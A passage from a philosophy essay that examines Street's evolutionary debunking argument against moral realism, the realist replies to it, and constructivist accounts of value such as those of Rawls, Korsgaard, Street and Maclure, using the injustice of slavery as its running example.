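| If someone does deliberate harm, you have reason to shun or punish them. | You have reason to seek them out and reward them. |

The first judgement needs little explanation. The two about family fit the theory of kin selection, which says that a tendency to help relatives can spread because relatives often carry the same genes. The last three fit the theory of reciprocal altruism, which says that individuals benefit from helping others who are likely to return the help. If most people's deepest values matched those in the right-hand column, that would be strong evidence that selection had not shaped them.

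Chimpanzees provide further evidence. They protect their young, and they tend to help others who have shared food with them, groomed them or supported their position in the group. Street suggests that when one chimpanzee helps another, the second experiences helping in return as called for, although it has no language in which to judge that it has a reason to do so.

Street thinks that our ancestors, long before they could speak, inherited tendencies to feel that a situation called for a certain response. These tendencies were simpler than a belief such as "one ought to help those who help you". She doesn't think anyone inherits beliefs of that kind, because selection works only on traits that parents pass on genetically, and upbringing and culture probably explain most of the differences in what people believe about such things. People can reflect on the inherited tendencies and reject them,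 but if the tendencies had been very different, our considered judgements would have been different too. Male lions often kill cubs that are not their own, and the mothers mate with them soon afterwards. If humans had evolved along those lines, we would presumably think differently about infanticide.

The injustice of slavery is not on Street's list. She does mention the deep human tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of one's own group, which favours the slaveholder. So a realist may hope that abolition shows people reaching a moral truth that selection had pushed them away from.

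### If selection had nothing to do with moral truth

A realist might say that selection had no relation to moral truth. Street compares forming values this way to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which might arrive, but only by luck. Countless things could conceivably be worth pursuing, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the values that helped our ancestors reproduce were also the true ones.

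Realists can reply that people have argued for thousands of years about how to live, and have given up some of the values they inherited. Street agrees that reflection has changed human values a great deal, but denies that it can correct for a bad start. People can assess a value only in the light of their other values, as they do when they look for reflective equilibrium. If most of the values they started with were wrong, they have been using mistaken values to judge other mistaken values. When abolitionists rejected contempt for outsiders, for example, they relied on sympathy, fairness and a hatred of being in someone else's power, which presumably also have an evolutionary history.

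This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that reflection lets us step outside all our values at once. It is less clear that the values people started with were mostly wrong. Street reaches that conclusion by treating every conceivable value as a possibility, so that "pain is bad" starts out no more likely to be true than "if something is purple, that is a reason to scream at it". Realists will deny that the two are anywhere near equally likely. But to explain why, they will have to cite their own evaluative convictions, and whether they are entitled to rely on those is the point in dispute, both here and in most of the later debate.

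### Did it pay to know what was right?

The realist can say instead that selection pushed people towards the truth. Derek Parfit suggested to Street that selection might have favoured human beings for their ability to respond to reasons, as it favoured cheetahs for their speed. On what she calls the tracking account, people believe they should care for their children because it is true that they should, and ancestors who could recognise such truths left more descendants than those who couldn't.

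Street prefers what she calls the adaptive link account. A reflex links the heat of a surface to pulling your hand away, which is useful whatever you think about hot surfaces. An evaluative judgement also links a situation to a response. Someone who feels that she ought to return a favour is more likely to return it, and returning favours tended to benefit our ancestors. Parents who thought they should care for their children left more descendants because they did care for them, and this explanation holds whether or not the thought was true.

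Street compares the two accounts as scientific hypotheses. The adaptive link account is more parsimonious, since it explains the same judgements without independent moral truths. It is also clearer. An animal that recognises a predator can avoid being its next meal, but nobody can bump into a non-natural moral truth, so it is hard to see what an animal would gain by recognising one. (This is also why the dilemma doesn't threaten our beliefs about predators.)

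Finally, the adaptive link account explains more than the tracking account. It can explain why people favour insiders, who were more likely to be relatives or to return a favour. A defender of the tracking account can hardly say that people favour insiders because insiders really do matter more. It is also uninformative to say that nobody screams at purple things because there is no reason to.

The adaptive link account also has a gap. Berker (2014), in *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*, asks why our ancestors evolved to make judgements about reasons at all, when urges alone would have produced the same behaviour using fewer resources. Street suspects that judgements are more flexible than reflexes, which is plausible but sketchy. The gap doesn't help the tracking account, though, because its defenders would have to explain what a creature gained by getting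 its judgements *right*.

### Moral facts that have effects

Naturalists seem better placed than other realists to explain why recognizing moral facts would have been useful. If injustice consists partly in frustrating human needs, as Boyd's view implies, then it has effects in the world, and our ancestors surely benefited from noticing when others were hungry, frightened or angry.

Street first asks whether such a naturalist is a realist. Railton's account ties a person's good to what that person would want if fully informed. Suppose that Ann would want a long life if fully informed, but her attitudes then change so much that she no longer would. On Railton's account, a long life is no longer part of her good. Street therefore classes the account as antirealist and does not object to it. Her targets are naturalists who think that goodness or injustice would consist in the same natural facts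 whatever attitudes people had.

She raises the dilemma against them again, this time about how we know what injustice consists in. Noticing that slavery frustrates people's needs does not tell us that injustice consists in this rather than, say, in disobeying one's superiors. Sturgeon and Brink rely on reflective equilibrium to find out what it consists in, but natural selection has influenced the judgements they start from. And it is even harder to see how a theory of what injustice consists in could have helped our ancestors survive.

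In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) argues that philosophers have given up on tracking too easily. Artiga's example is the cricket, which has fine hairs at the rear of its abdomen that detect moving air. Air moved by an approaching predator sets off nerve cells, and the cricket runs the other way. Selection favoured this system partly because the nerve cells usually fired when a predator was there, and partly because the cricket then ran. Neither would have been any use without the other. Artiga concludes that the tracking account and the adaptive link account are compatible, so moral judgements might have spread both because they were true (tracking) and because of what they led people to do (adaptive link).

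He also rejects the appeal to parsimony. The dilemma is supposed to show that realism has unacceptable consequences, so Street has to grant for the sake of argument that there are moral facts, and can't then object that they make realism less parsimonious. If they do, they do so regardless of evolution.

Artiga is right about parsimony, but his cricket example supports him less. The cricket's nerve cells respond to air that the predator moves, and moral judgements would need something comparable to respond to. Street already accepts that people have to notice when someone has helped them. She denies that they also detect a further fact, that they ought to return the help, and the cricket example gives no reason to think they do. Artiga claims only that nobody has ruled tracking out. That may be enough for a naturalist, but it doesn't help Enoch much, because he thinks that moral facts cause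 nothing.

*Tracking the Moral Truth* offers non-naturalists a way round this problem. It argues that moral truths can acquire causal powers that they lack in themselves, and that individual organisms could have evolved the ability to track these truths even though selection itself did not track them. People do many things that selection never favoured as such. But someone who learns morality from her parents is responding to her parents, and the proposal needs to explain how moral truth affects what she learns.

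### Could one thing explain both the judgement and the truth?

Two things can match without either causing the other. In an example from Berker, someone intends to stay home sick the next day and tells a friend, who believes her. The next day she stays home. The friend's belief didn't keep her at home, and her staying home didn't cause the belief, which her friend had already formed. Her intention explains both.

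Several realists have applied this idea to morality, in what philosophers call third-factor accounts. Enoch's appeal to the goodness of survival is one example, and it has three steps:

1. Survival is at least somewhat good.
2. Selection favoured creatures that valued whatever helped them survive.
3. So selection tended to make creatures value things that really are good.

The third factor is that a certain kind of behaviour promotes survival. This fact causes people, through selection, to value the behaviour, and it also makes the behaviour good. Nobody had to detect a moral fact, so the realist doesn't need the tracking account.

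Skarsaune's *Darwin and Moral Realism* starts from pleasure instead. Selection made us enjoy nourishing food, sex, social standing and our children's welfare, because individuals who enjoyed these things pursued them more vigorously and left more offspring. People then came to value what they enjoyed. If pleasure is usually good for the person who feels it, though selection did not make it good, then most of what people came to value in this way is good because it is pleasant.

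Skarsaune doesn't need to prove that pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad. If they aren't, many or most of our evaluative beliefs are false anyway, including the belief that a headache is a reason to take an aspirin. Scepticism would then be correct, and the fact that realism leads to scepticism would not count against realism.

Street had anticipated an appeal to pain. She suggests that a sensation isn't a pain unless the creature that has it is inclined to want it to stop. Some patients report that after certain drugs or operations they feel the same sensation as before but no longer mind it. It would be odd to insist that the sensation itself still gives them a reason to get rid of it. If a pain is bad only because the sufferer minds it, its badness depends on an evaluative attitude.

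Skarsaune replies that this confuses disliking a sensation with judging that it is bad. Realists such as Parfit and Thomas Nagel think that pain is bad regardless of what anyone judges, and they never denied that being in pain involves disliking something. This reply seems right, and the case resembles that of Hitler's values.

A more serious objection is that third-factor accounts assume what they are supposed to explain. Suppose a man wants to know whether he can trust his eyesight. He sees a table and six chairs, and reasons that since there *are* a table and six chairs, his eyes must be working. This gives him no reason to trust them. A better argument is that animals have to avoid obstacles and escape predators, so those that saw accurately tended to survive. This argument is also circular in a way, because biologists used their eyes to discover it, but it does explain why eyesight would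 be reliable. Street thinks third-factor theorists are like the man counting chairs. They assume that survival or pleasure is good, note that evolution led us to think so, and conclude that evolution led us to the truth.

The comparison is a little unfair to Skarsaune. Given that pleasure is good, he explains why many of our other judgements would also be true, though not how we came to be right about pleasure.

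Even if the account works, a moral realist still has much to explain. Skarsaune's premise is that pain is bad *for the person who suffers it*. It follows that an enslaved woman has a reason to escape, but not that the planter has a reason to free her. On the same premise, the comforts he gets from her work count in favour of keeping her. Enoch's premise about survival also doesn't settle whose survival should matter to whom. Skarsaune thinks that selection influences us less where pleasure and pain are not involved, and mentions that most people he knows reject the bias against outsiders. That may show that selection didn't prevent people from discovering that slavery is unjust, but it doesn't explain how they discovered it.

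Clarke-Doane's comparison with geometry suggests a more drastic way to remove the coincidence. If there were as many sets of moral facts as there are geometries, nearly any consistent morality would fit one of them, so evolution could hardly have given us a morality that fit none. But the realist would then face the problem, which Clarke-Doane raised again in 2026, that knowing such facts doesn't settle what to do.

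### Moral knowledge as a by-product

Realists can suggest that moral knowledge, like skill at astrophysics, may have grown out of other abilities that selection favoured. Street replies that the ability to grasp independent moral truths would have to be complex and specialised, and that such abilities don't arise by accident. Nobody thinks that the human eye, in its present form, is a side effect of selection for something else. If the realist says that moral knowledge grew out of a simpler ability to grasp moral truths, he has to explain where that simpler ability came from.

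In *Dehorning the Darwinian dilemma for normative realism*, Deem (2016) defends the by-product view. He objects that the comparison with the eye begs the question, because it assumes the capacity for evaluative judgement evolved in the way the eye did. The comparison also leaves out the work of researchers who explain other sophisticated mental traits, including religious belief, as by-products.

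The eye does seem a poor model for moral thinking, which may need only general abilities, such as imagining oneself in someone else's position and noticing when one has applied a principle unevenly. An abolitionist could make much of the case against slavery with those two abilities. Astrophysicists rely on general abilities too, but they can also use telescopes to test their theories against starlight. Non-naturalists have no similar test for claims about justice, so the by-product view explains how people came to reason about justice but not why their conclusions would match independent facts.

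Scanlon might answer that good practical reasoning is all anyone needs to know what reasons they have. Mähringer (2023) replies in *Reason monolithism* that Scanlon has to assume the faculty of reason could have taken only one form, an assumption Mähringer considers scientifically implausible. If creatures with a different evolutionary history would reason differently about what counts in favour of what, Scanlon needs to explain why our way of reasoning is correct.

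### How much of this is about evolution?

Berker thinks that Street conflates two arguments. The first is about evolution, and third-factor accounts answer it. The second appears when she rejects those accounts as question-begging, and it is the old problem of how to justify relying on our most basic faculties without using them. Berker considers this one of the hardest problems in philosophy, but argues that evolution adds little to it and that giving up realism doesn't solve it.

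To show this, he turns the objections to third-factor accounts against Street's own view. She says that constructivists have no coincidence to explain, because selection helped to give people their values, and what they have reason to do follows from those values. Berker points out that this explanation works only for a person's judgements about her own reasons. When an abolitionist judges that a planter has reason to free his slaves, Street's view implies that the truth of her judgement depends on what the *planter* values, which is as independent of the abolitionist's mind as any fact a realist believes in.

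The abolitionist could find out what the planter values and use constructivism to work out what he has reason to do, but she would have to know that constructivism is true. A realist could likewise find out how much pain slavery causes and apply the principle that pain is bad. If Street may ask how the realist knows that principle, the realist may ask how Street knows that constructivism is true.

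Street answers that one can reach a theory like hers without relying on any particular values. An alien who valued entirely different things could accept it for the same reasons as she does. Berker doubts this. Street's argument depends on views about what makes one explanation better than another, and about when pain gives someone a reason. Suppose an alien were more certain that the ideally coherent Caligula has no good reason to torture people than of anything else about reasons. It would reject Street's theory, however well it understood the dilemma.

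Berker's objections are persuasive, and constructivists gain much less from the dilemma than Street supposes. But non-naturalists still have a difficulty that goes beyond the old sceptical problem. We can explain how tables and predators affect our eyes, but there is no similar explanation of how moral facts affect our judgements. This difficulty would remain if human values came entirely from upbringing, so evolution isn't its source. Street agrees, writing that any good explanation of our values will serve her purpose if it covers enough of them and doesn't mention independent moral truths.

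### What the argument would show if it worked

Realism might survive even if every premise is true. Berker notes that Street dismisses the sceptical result as implausible without arguing against it. So she could establish at most that either there are no stance-independent truths about value or we know hardly any of them. An error theorist would accept the argument up to this point. Most realists think they know that slavery is unjust, so the dilemma is a fair challenge to them. But some may prefer to accept more doubt, and Skarsaune says that a realist should expect a greater risk of error than an antirealist does.

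The argument also doesn't favour contextual constructivism over the Kantian kind. Korsgaard doesn't believe in stance-independent moral truths either, so the dilemma doesn't apply to her view. She can accept that selection gave slaveholders a bias against outsiders and still hold that reason commits them to valuing everyone's humanity. Similarly, selection may have made people bad at judging probabilities, but this doesn't change how probable anything is.

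Kantians face a version of Mähringer's question to Scanlon, because they too must explain why creatures that evolved differently would reason to the same conclusions. They can answer that their conclusions follow from valuing anything at all, and invite people to check the steps. Some of those steps are doubtful, but not because of anything biologists have discovered. Maclure therefore needs arguments against the Kantians that don't rely on evolution, such as his claim that their procedures test values people already had.

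### Cooperation and where it stops

Maclure also uses evolution to explain how morality began. He draws on the psychologists Michael Tomasello and Joshua Greene, who both think morality evolved because it helped people cooperate.

Tomasello, who has spent much of his career comparing young children with apes, argues in *A Natural History of Human Morality* (2016) that early humans came to depend on one another for food. Two people who hunted together each needed the other to do their part, and they learned to hold each other to standards that applied to anyone in the same role. People who took more than their fair share had trouble finding partners. Later, when groups grew larger and competed with one another, people came to treat their group's standards as binding on all its members.

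In *Moral Tribes* (2013), Greene starts from the problem that everyone in a group does better if all cooperate, but each is tempted to let the others do the work. Gratitude, guilt and anger at cheats help solve this problem. Greene argues that these feelings evolved for life within a group, and that they can worsen conflicts between groups because each side is sure of its own morality.

Tomasello's account suits Maclure better than Street's list of inherited tendencies does, because in it people make commitments and hold one another to them at a very early stage, so shared practice exists almost from the start. It may also help Maclure with Berker's objection. If moral truths depend on shared norms, and people learn those norms from one another, it isn't surprising that they are often right about other people's reasons as well as their own. This explanation works only within a society, however.

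Cooperation can't fully explain morality. Slaveholding planters kept their word to one another, looked after each other's interests and rode together on patrols to catch people who had escaped, and this cooperation made slavery harder to end. Maclure explains equal dignity by later history rather than biology. The dates support him, because opinion about slavery in Britain and the northern United States changed enormously between 1750 and 1850, too short a period for human nature to have changed much.

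This creates a problem for Maclure's use of the Darwinian dilemma. The more of our morality history explains, the less natural selection explains, so the first premise is weakest for the values he cares about most. He can use Street's point that any good explanation will serve, including a historical one. But realists have more to say about history than about prehistory. The people who turned against slavery listened to those who had escaped it, argued about what they heard and changed their minds, which looks much more like discovery than natural selection does. Sturgeon would add that they turned against slavery partly because it was unjust. Maclure has to show that historians can explain abolition just as well without appealing to the injustice of slavery. Perhaps they can, since the suffering and resistance of enslaved people explain a great deal by themselves, but biology won't settle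 the matter.

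## Does constructing values require values that were not constructed?

Even if historians can explain abolition without mentioning the injustice of slavery, constructivists still have to say what their constructions start from. In Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. If their love makes things pious, they could have made murder pious by loving it. If they love things because they are already pious, piety doesn't depend on the gods.

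In *Moral Realism: A Defence* (2003), Russ Shafer-Landau puts a similar dilemma to constructivists. Suppose they say that slavery is unjust because people who reasoned in a certain way would reject it. If moral requirements restrict how these people reason, for instance by making them treat everyone as equals, those requirements hold before anyone constructs anything, which looks like realism. If no moral requirements restrict their reasoning, the results are arbitrary, and nothing ensures that they will reject slavery. Shafer-Landau adds that before giving up a central moral conviction because of such a procedure, we would need to be more confident in the procedure than in the conviction, and that we are very unlikely to be.

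This leaves constructivists more options than it seems to. A restriction on reasoning need not be moral. If people have to take the means to their ends and avoid contradicting themselves, they can't reach just any conclusion, although they may still accept slavery. A standard that nobody constructed also might not be stance-independent, if it belongs to the activity of reasoning itself.

The danger also depends on how much a constructivist is trying to explain. In *Constructivism About Reasons*, Southwood distinguishes normative explanations from constitutive ones. A normative explanation of why particular institutions are just can cite a more general truth about justice. A constitutive explanation is an account of what being just, or being a reason, consists in, so it can't rely on truths of the kind it is meant to explain. A constructivist can therefore take some values for granted when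 constructing others, but not when explaining what all value consists in.

### Equality in Rawls, agency in Korsgaard

Rawls openly starts from the equality of persons. Southwood thinks Rawls is plausibly giving a normative explanation, on which institutions are just because they have the kind of impartiality that the original position, with its veil of ignorance, requires. If so, relying on a value he didn't construct isn't a problem for Rawls's theory of justice, but it does mean the theory can't tell us what values in general are.

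Southwood credits Ronald Dworkin with the suggestion that Rawls is really an intuitionist who uses the original position to make independent truths about justice vivid. But Rawls may have another source for equality. In *Expressivism and Constructivism*, Lenman (2012) thinks that Rawls's 1980 lectures treat the fit between principles and citizens' understanding of themselves as more basic than what the parties would agree to. On this reading, equality belongs in the procedure because citizens of a democracy already see themselves as equals.

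Basing justice on how people see themselves avoids realism but invites the charge that it is arbitrary, since people who saw themselves as natural masters would presumably end up with different principles. Walden writes in *The Euthyphro Dilemma* (2015) that Rawls accepts that justice depends on us in this way and denies that a political theory needs any stronger kind of objectivity. Zhou also argues in *Can Rawls' Constructivism Avoid the Euthyphro Dilemma?* (2015) that Rawls can answer the charges of both realism and relativism. But someone who wants to know what makes slavery unjust still has to ask whether people really are equals or only see themselves that way.

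Korsgaard tries to avoid the choice. She accepts that reasoning is subject to norms that nobody constructs, but denies that they are independent of reasoners, because they are constitutive of acting for reasons. Similarly, you don't invent the rule against contradicting yourself when you start an argument, yet it's hard to see what that rule would require of creatures who never asserted anything.

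This is a good reply in principle, but to condemn slavery Korsgaard needs the value of humanity as well as the rule about means and ends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many critics think she can derive this value from agency only by assuming a realist premise about what human beings are worth.

There is also a doubt about whether requirements of rationality have any authority of their own, which the philosophers John Broome and Niko Kolodny have pressed. Suppose a planter intends to recapture a woman who has escaped, and knows that he will need dogs. Rationality requires him either to get the dogs or to give up the plan. It is hard to believe that the gain in coherence is any reason at all to get the dogs. (This is a different worry from Enoch's question about why anyone should be an agent and not a "shmagent".)

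### The rules that Street needs

Street accepts that no moral requirement restricts the values people start with, and that a coherent Caligula would therefore have reason to torture. She can reply to Shafer-Landau that the conviction that slavery is unjust is one of the attitudes from which people construct their reasons. Since most people now hold it firmly, the construction will usually preserve it. But this reply reassures only people who already hold the conviction, and the planter may not hold it.

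Even Street needs some rules to settle what follows from a person's values, and they can't simply come from that person's own opinions. Schwartz and Velasco (2018), in *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism*, discuss a problem that R. Jay Wallace raised about these rules. If the rules are unexplained normative truths, Street's view is partly realist after all. If they aren't normative at all, it is unclear why anyone should follow them.

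Schwartz and Velasco argue that the rules aren't normative and don't need to be. They use Street's example of Ann, who cares above all about counting blades of grass. Ann believes that she needs a calculator for this and that she can buy one. In every possible situation where her beliefs are true and she carries out her intention to count the grass, she buys a calculator. Schwartz and Velasco therefore say that her attitudes "practically entail" buying one. Whether they do is a question of logic, so no further value is involved.

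Ann doesn't also need a principle telling her to take the means to her ends, just as someone who reasons logically doesn't need a premise about logic. Schwartz and Velasco compare the objection that she does to Lewis Carroll's story "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895). The Tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but won't accept the conclusion until Achilles adds a premise saying that it follows from them. The Tortoise then asks for another premise saying that the conclusion follows from all of these, and so on forever.

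The reply works well for Ann, who has a single aim. But a planter might intend both to keep his estate and to leave every human being free, while believing that he can't keep the estate without slaves. There is no possible situation in which his beliefs are true and both intentions are fulfilled. Every action then follows trivially from his attitudes, as every conclusion follows from contradictory premises.

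Schwartz and Velasco introduce a looser kind of entailment for cases where several courses of action would serve a person's ends. A function ranks the options, for example by how many of the person's strong values each would satisfy. They insist that this function be independent of the values it ranks. But one function might count the planter's values while another weighs how much he cares about each, and the two might give different answers about whether he ought to free his slaves. If neither function is correct, the answer is arbitrary, but if one is, there is a standard for weighing values that doesn't come from anybody's valuing. Street would then need something that nobody constructed, although it is a much smaller assumption than the equality of persons.

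### Could history supply the missing standard?

Maclure faces the corresponding question of what gives social practices their authority, given that slavery was a social practice too. If practices have authority only when they meet some further standard, then practice itself didn't create that standard.

His best reply is that people never have to judge all their practices at once. They can criticise one by the standards they find in other practices. But this means accepting that nothing outside a society's past and present practices makes them right, and that a different history might therefore have produced different values with an equal claim to be correct.

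Walden explains why bringing in more people or more time doesn't help. Someone who deliberates is looking for more than her own opinion, which is why realists think individual attitudes can't make things right. A community that deliberates together is also looking for more than its own opinion, and adding outsiders or later generations only raises the same objection. Walden argues that even if people revised their values forever, the endless series of revisions would still be one large procedure, and its results would be right only because people had arrived at them.

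Walden's own solution uses an idea from the philosophy of mathematics. Some philosophers think there can be no set of all sets, because we can always form a further set from any collection of sets. Walden thinks the same is true of perspectives. A historian can study the planters' view of the world, a later scholar can study the historian's biases, and there is no last perspective from which someone surveys all the others. If constructing values involves taking account of every perspective, nobody can complete the construction, even in principle. The injustice of slavery would then depend neither on a finished body of opinion nor on a fact independent of all opinion.

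The proposal might appeal to Maclure, since it explains why no society's consensus is ever final. But the procedure must also include the planter's perspective. Walden allows it to discount some perspectives heavily, so the argument about slavery becomes one about how much to discount the planter's. Someone who thinks slavery was already unjust in 1840 may also wonder how a construction that nobody could complete could have made it unjust.

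Some constructivists influenced by Hegel keep a qualified form of realism instead. In one version described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, a society's norms can hide what really matters, and experiencing suffering helps people detect injustice. If Maclure adopted this view, he could explain why the testimony of enslaved people should count for more than the customs of slaveholders. But he would then be treating injustice as something people detect, and not only as something their practices define.

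### Cohen on facts and principles

G. A. Cohen's article *Facts and Principles* (2003) approaches the question from another direction. Cohen argues that any moral principle that rests on facts must rest in the end on a principle that doesn't. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. If a fact supports a principle, something explains why it does.
2. The explanation includes a more basic principle, which holds whether or not the fact does.
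3. If the more basic principle rests on a fact too, the same reasoning applies to it.
4. This can't go on forever, because someone who clearly understands why she holds her principles doesn't have an endless series of them.
5. So there must be a principle that rests on no facts.

Suppose someone says that nobody should own another person because owners can sell children away from their parents. This fact supports the principle because it is wrong to cause people terrible grief for profit. The principle about grief would hold even if human beings could not feel grief, though they would never need to apply it.

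Cohen's main target was Rawls, whose parties choose principles of justice based partly on general facts about psychology and society. If Cohen is right, something more basic, such as the equality of persons, explains why those facts matter. He concludes that Rawls constructed rules for regulating a society and mistook them for the fundamental principles of justice.

Cohen's argument doesn't establish realism, because it concerns how principles support one another and leaves open whether the most basic ones are stance-independent. Korsgaard could say that practical reason supplies them. Some other Kantians would find this reply harder to make. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Stephen Engstrom argues that a coherent Caligula is conceivable, but that general facts about moral sensibility and people's dependence on one another mean he would have no reason to be cruel. Cohen would ask which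 principle makes those facts relevant.

This argument is a bigger problem for Maclure. Canadians accept the equal dignity of all human beings. If this fact supports the principle that nobody may own anyone else, the reason might be that people should respect the statuses their society has established. But Canadian practice didn't create that more general principle, and the principle would also have required Virginians to respect the status of slaveholder.

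Maclure should probably answer that equal dignity consists in collective acceptance, as money does, rather than being *supported* by it. Cohen's argument doesn't apply to claims about what something consists in. One can still ask why anyone should care about a status that consists only in people's accepting it.

### Can reasons be made out of judgements about reasons?

Scanlon constructs right and wrong out of reasons but denies that we can construct reasons in the same way. He thinks reflective equilibrium is the best method for finding out what reasons we have. But as Lenman reports the objection, people who use the method have to make judgements about reasons at every stage, and its results are only as good as those judgements. A constructivist therefore can't say that surviving the process is what makes a judgement sound. Rawls avoids this particular difficulty because the parties in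 the original position look after their clients' interests and don't have to judge what is just.

Street thinks the circle is harmless because each judgement must be tested against the others and none comes first, much as the sailors in Otto Neurath's comparison rebuild their ship at sea, standing on some planks while they replace others. Scanlon can reply that this is how people check their judgements, and that relying on a mistaken judgement doesn't make it correct.

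Lenman considers whether the process could start from something other than judgements. Perhaps a thing is red if its looking red survives certain checks, such as looking again, asking other people and making sure the light is normal. The checks start from experiences, not beliefs about what is red, so the account is not circular. Perhaps constructivists could likewise start from a raw feeling that something is called for.

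The philosopher Michael Ridge doubts that there is any such feeling. Even if there were, feelings with no content couldn't support or contradict one another, as judgements must in Street's account. Ridge also asks what a person is judging when she judges that she has a reason. If she is judging that this judgement fits her other judgements about reasons, the explanation is circular. If she is ascribing a special normative property to something, her judgement is false, since Street denies that there are any such properties. True conclusions about reasons would then consist in what follows from many false judgements, which would be strange.

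### Where realists stop

Constructivists can fairly reply that realists also stop at something unexplained. A non-naturalist who is asked why selling children away from their parents counts against slavery will eventually say that it just does. Shafer-Landau admits that at this point "there won't be any illuminating explanation". So constructivism's unexplained starting point can't be a decisive objection to it.

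But constructivists had hoped to explain what realists leave unexplained, and Shafer-Landau concedes that this promise amounts to "a potentially devastating argument against realism". If both sides have to leave something unexplained, constructivists lose that argument, and the two views have to be compared by what each leaves unexplained. For Street, it is rules about means and ends that hardly anyone doubts, but these are not guaranteed to imply that slavery is wrong. For a non-naturalist, it is a general truth about how people may treat one another. This immediately implies that slavery is wrong, but it is hard to explain how anyone knows it. Korsgaard hopes to begin almost as modestly as Street and still reach the non-naturalist's conclusion, so much of her case depends on the disputed steps in between.

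### Is constructivism an answer about what values are?

Some critics think constructivists haven't offered an account of what values are. In *Can there be a global, interesting, coherent constructivism about practical reason?* (2009), Enoch finds the view surprisingly hard even to characterise. He suspects that nobody can coherently apply it to all of practical reason and keep it interestingly constructivist.

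One complaint is that disputes among constructivists look like ordinary moral disputes. If one constructivist says that moral truths are whatever a certain procedure produces, and another prefers a different procedure, a realist or an expressivist could agree with either. Southwood answers with an example from cricket. One person thinks a batsman is out if the umpire gives him out, and another thinks he is out if the bowler appeals at more than 100 decibels. The second view is silly, but they disagree about what being out *is*. Two constructivists can likewise disagree about what it is for something to be a reason.

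Nadeem Hussain and Nishi Shah raised a harder objection to Korsgaard in 2006. She argues that we have to value our own humanity, but doesn't say what valuing is. If it is believing something about humanity, they ask what the belief is. If it is an attitude more like love, her view may be a kind of expressivism. Until she explains what valuing is, they say, she hasn't given an alternative to the familiar theories. Ridge similarly complains that constructivists have yet to produce an approach that is "thoroughgoing, novel, and plausible".

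Korsgaard thinks such critics have too narrow an idea of metaethics because they assume that moral judgements can be true only if moral words stand for something in the world. In her view, a concept such as equity is a proposed solution to the practical problem of how to distribute goods, not the name of a property. Southwood also treats constructivism as a theory of what explains truths about reasons, not of what the word "reason" means.

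This seems right as a general point about method, since chemists discovered what water is without a theory of the word "water". But Street, unlike the chemists, explains her subject in terms of people's judgements about it, so she needs to say what judgements about reasons are. Maclure can describe laws, protests and blame before saying what any moral word means, but he still hasn't said what people accept when they accept that everyone has equal dignity.

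The dispute also affects whether constructivism undermines itself. Guardo raises the worry that if constructivism is a judgement about what people have reason to do, then by its own account it is true only from some standpoints. A realist could say that it is false from hers and ignore it. The worry disappears if a theory of what reasons are isn't a judgement about what anyone has reason to do. Constructivism could then be a truth that nobody constructed without contradicting itself, because it would not be a value.

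### Two ways to supply the missing meaning

Schwartz and Velasco try to meet Ridge's challenge by giving a meaning to "ought". They begin by correcting Street, who says that "Ann has reason to buy a calculator" follows from Ann's own standpoint. When Ann deliberates, she thinks about grass and calculators and not about her reasons, and she finishes by deciding *to buy a calculator*. A sentence about what she ought to do is a comment on this reasoning, much as "that follows" is a comment on an argument and not one of its premises. They therefore propose:

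**"S ought to do A" is true if S's attitudes practically entail doing A.**

Having *a* reason requires less. Someone who wants to get to Amarillo, a city far to the north, has a reason to start walking north, because doing so makes her slightly more likely to arrive. But if she could drive, it isn't true that she ought to walk.

The proposal does differ from expressivism and naturalism. According to expressivists, someone who says that a planter ought to free the people he owns is taking a stand in favour of his freeing them. On Schwartz and Velasco's account, the speaker is only reporting what the planter's attitudes entail. Naturalists have a different kind of fact in mind, since no experiment could show what follows from a set of attitudes. Street makes the same point with baseball, where a runner is safe because that follows from the rules and what happened, not because an ideal umpire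 would say so.

But the account oddly implies that an abolitionist isn't taking sides when she tells a planter that he ought to free his slaves, though she surely is. She could say the same thing if she didn't care what happened to the slaves, and what she says is false if the planter's attitudes don't entail freeing them. Schwartz and Velasco also defer defining "right" and "wrong", so they haven't yet explained what "slavery is unjust" means. To adapt their definition, a contextual constructivist would have to replace one person's attitudes with a whole society's practices, which conflict even more.

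Lenman thinks constructivists should accept expressivism. In his view, judgements about reasons are a special kind of desire. To think something is a reason is, roughly, to favour letting it guide action in pursuit of aims that can withstand scrutiny in light of one's other reasons. For moral reasons, the aims must be ones we might all agree to endorse, so far as we are reasonable. Lenman's conviction that torture is wrong is a deep unwillingness to accept any norms for his society that permit it, and anyone who wants to share a moral community with him has to reckon with that.

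This gives Hussain and Shah the account of valuing they asked for. It also gives Lenman a reply to Scanlon, because desires can be the starting points of reflection without already being true.

Expressivism also changes the answer to Socrates's question. An expressivist can treat "Would slavery be just if everyone approved of it?" as a moral question and answer that it would not. Lenman follows Simon Blackburn, who points out that supposing torture would stop being wrong if one changed one's mind is a terrible way to think about torture. So Lenman can deny that approval could make slavery just without appealing to independent moral facts.

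The drawback is that constructivism no longer explains what makes slavery unjust. Lenman treats it as an account of how people should justify moral claims to one another, and he defends it on moral grounds. In the alternative he mentions, one person claims superior wisdom and forces everyone else to defer, and he thinks there are extremely good moral reasons to reject that. Like Rawls, he relies on a value that comes before the construction. If Maclure did the same, he could explain what people are doing when they call slavery unjust, but he would have to give up the claim that their shared practices make it unjust.

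## Can a whole society be wrong about what is right?

Maclure's main evidence that shared practices make values is the way moral opinion changes. He uses the example of Canada's residential schools. For more than a century, officials took Indigenous children from their families and sent them to boarding schools, many of them run by Catholic or Protestant churches. The schools kept the children from their relatives during the school year and forbade them to speak their own languages. Few people now think this was acceptable, and Maclure dates the change in Canadians' judgements to the years since the 1960s. His argument runs roughly like this:

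1. Most Canadians once accepted the schools, and few people now defend them.
2. Before opinion changed, Indigenous peoples resisted the policy and fought for recognition.
3. Such struggles are generally necessary, because people who benefit from an arrangement are good at rationalising it.
4. Historians and sociologists can therefore explain the change without supposing that Canadians perceived an independent moral fact or worked through a Kantian procedure.
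5. Other things being equal, the simpler explanation is better.
6. So moral truth is not independent of people's attitudes, their deliberations and their resistance to what they see as injustice.

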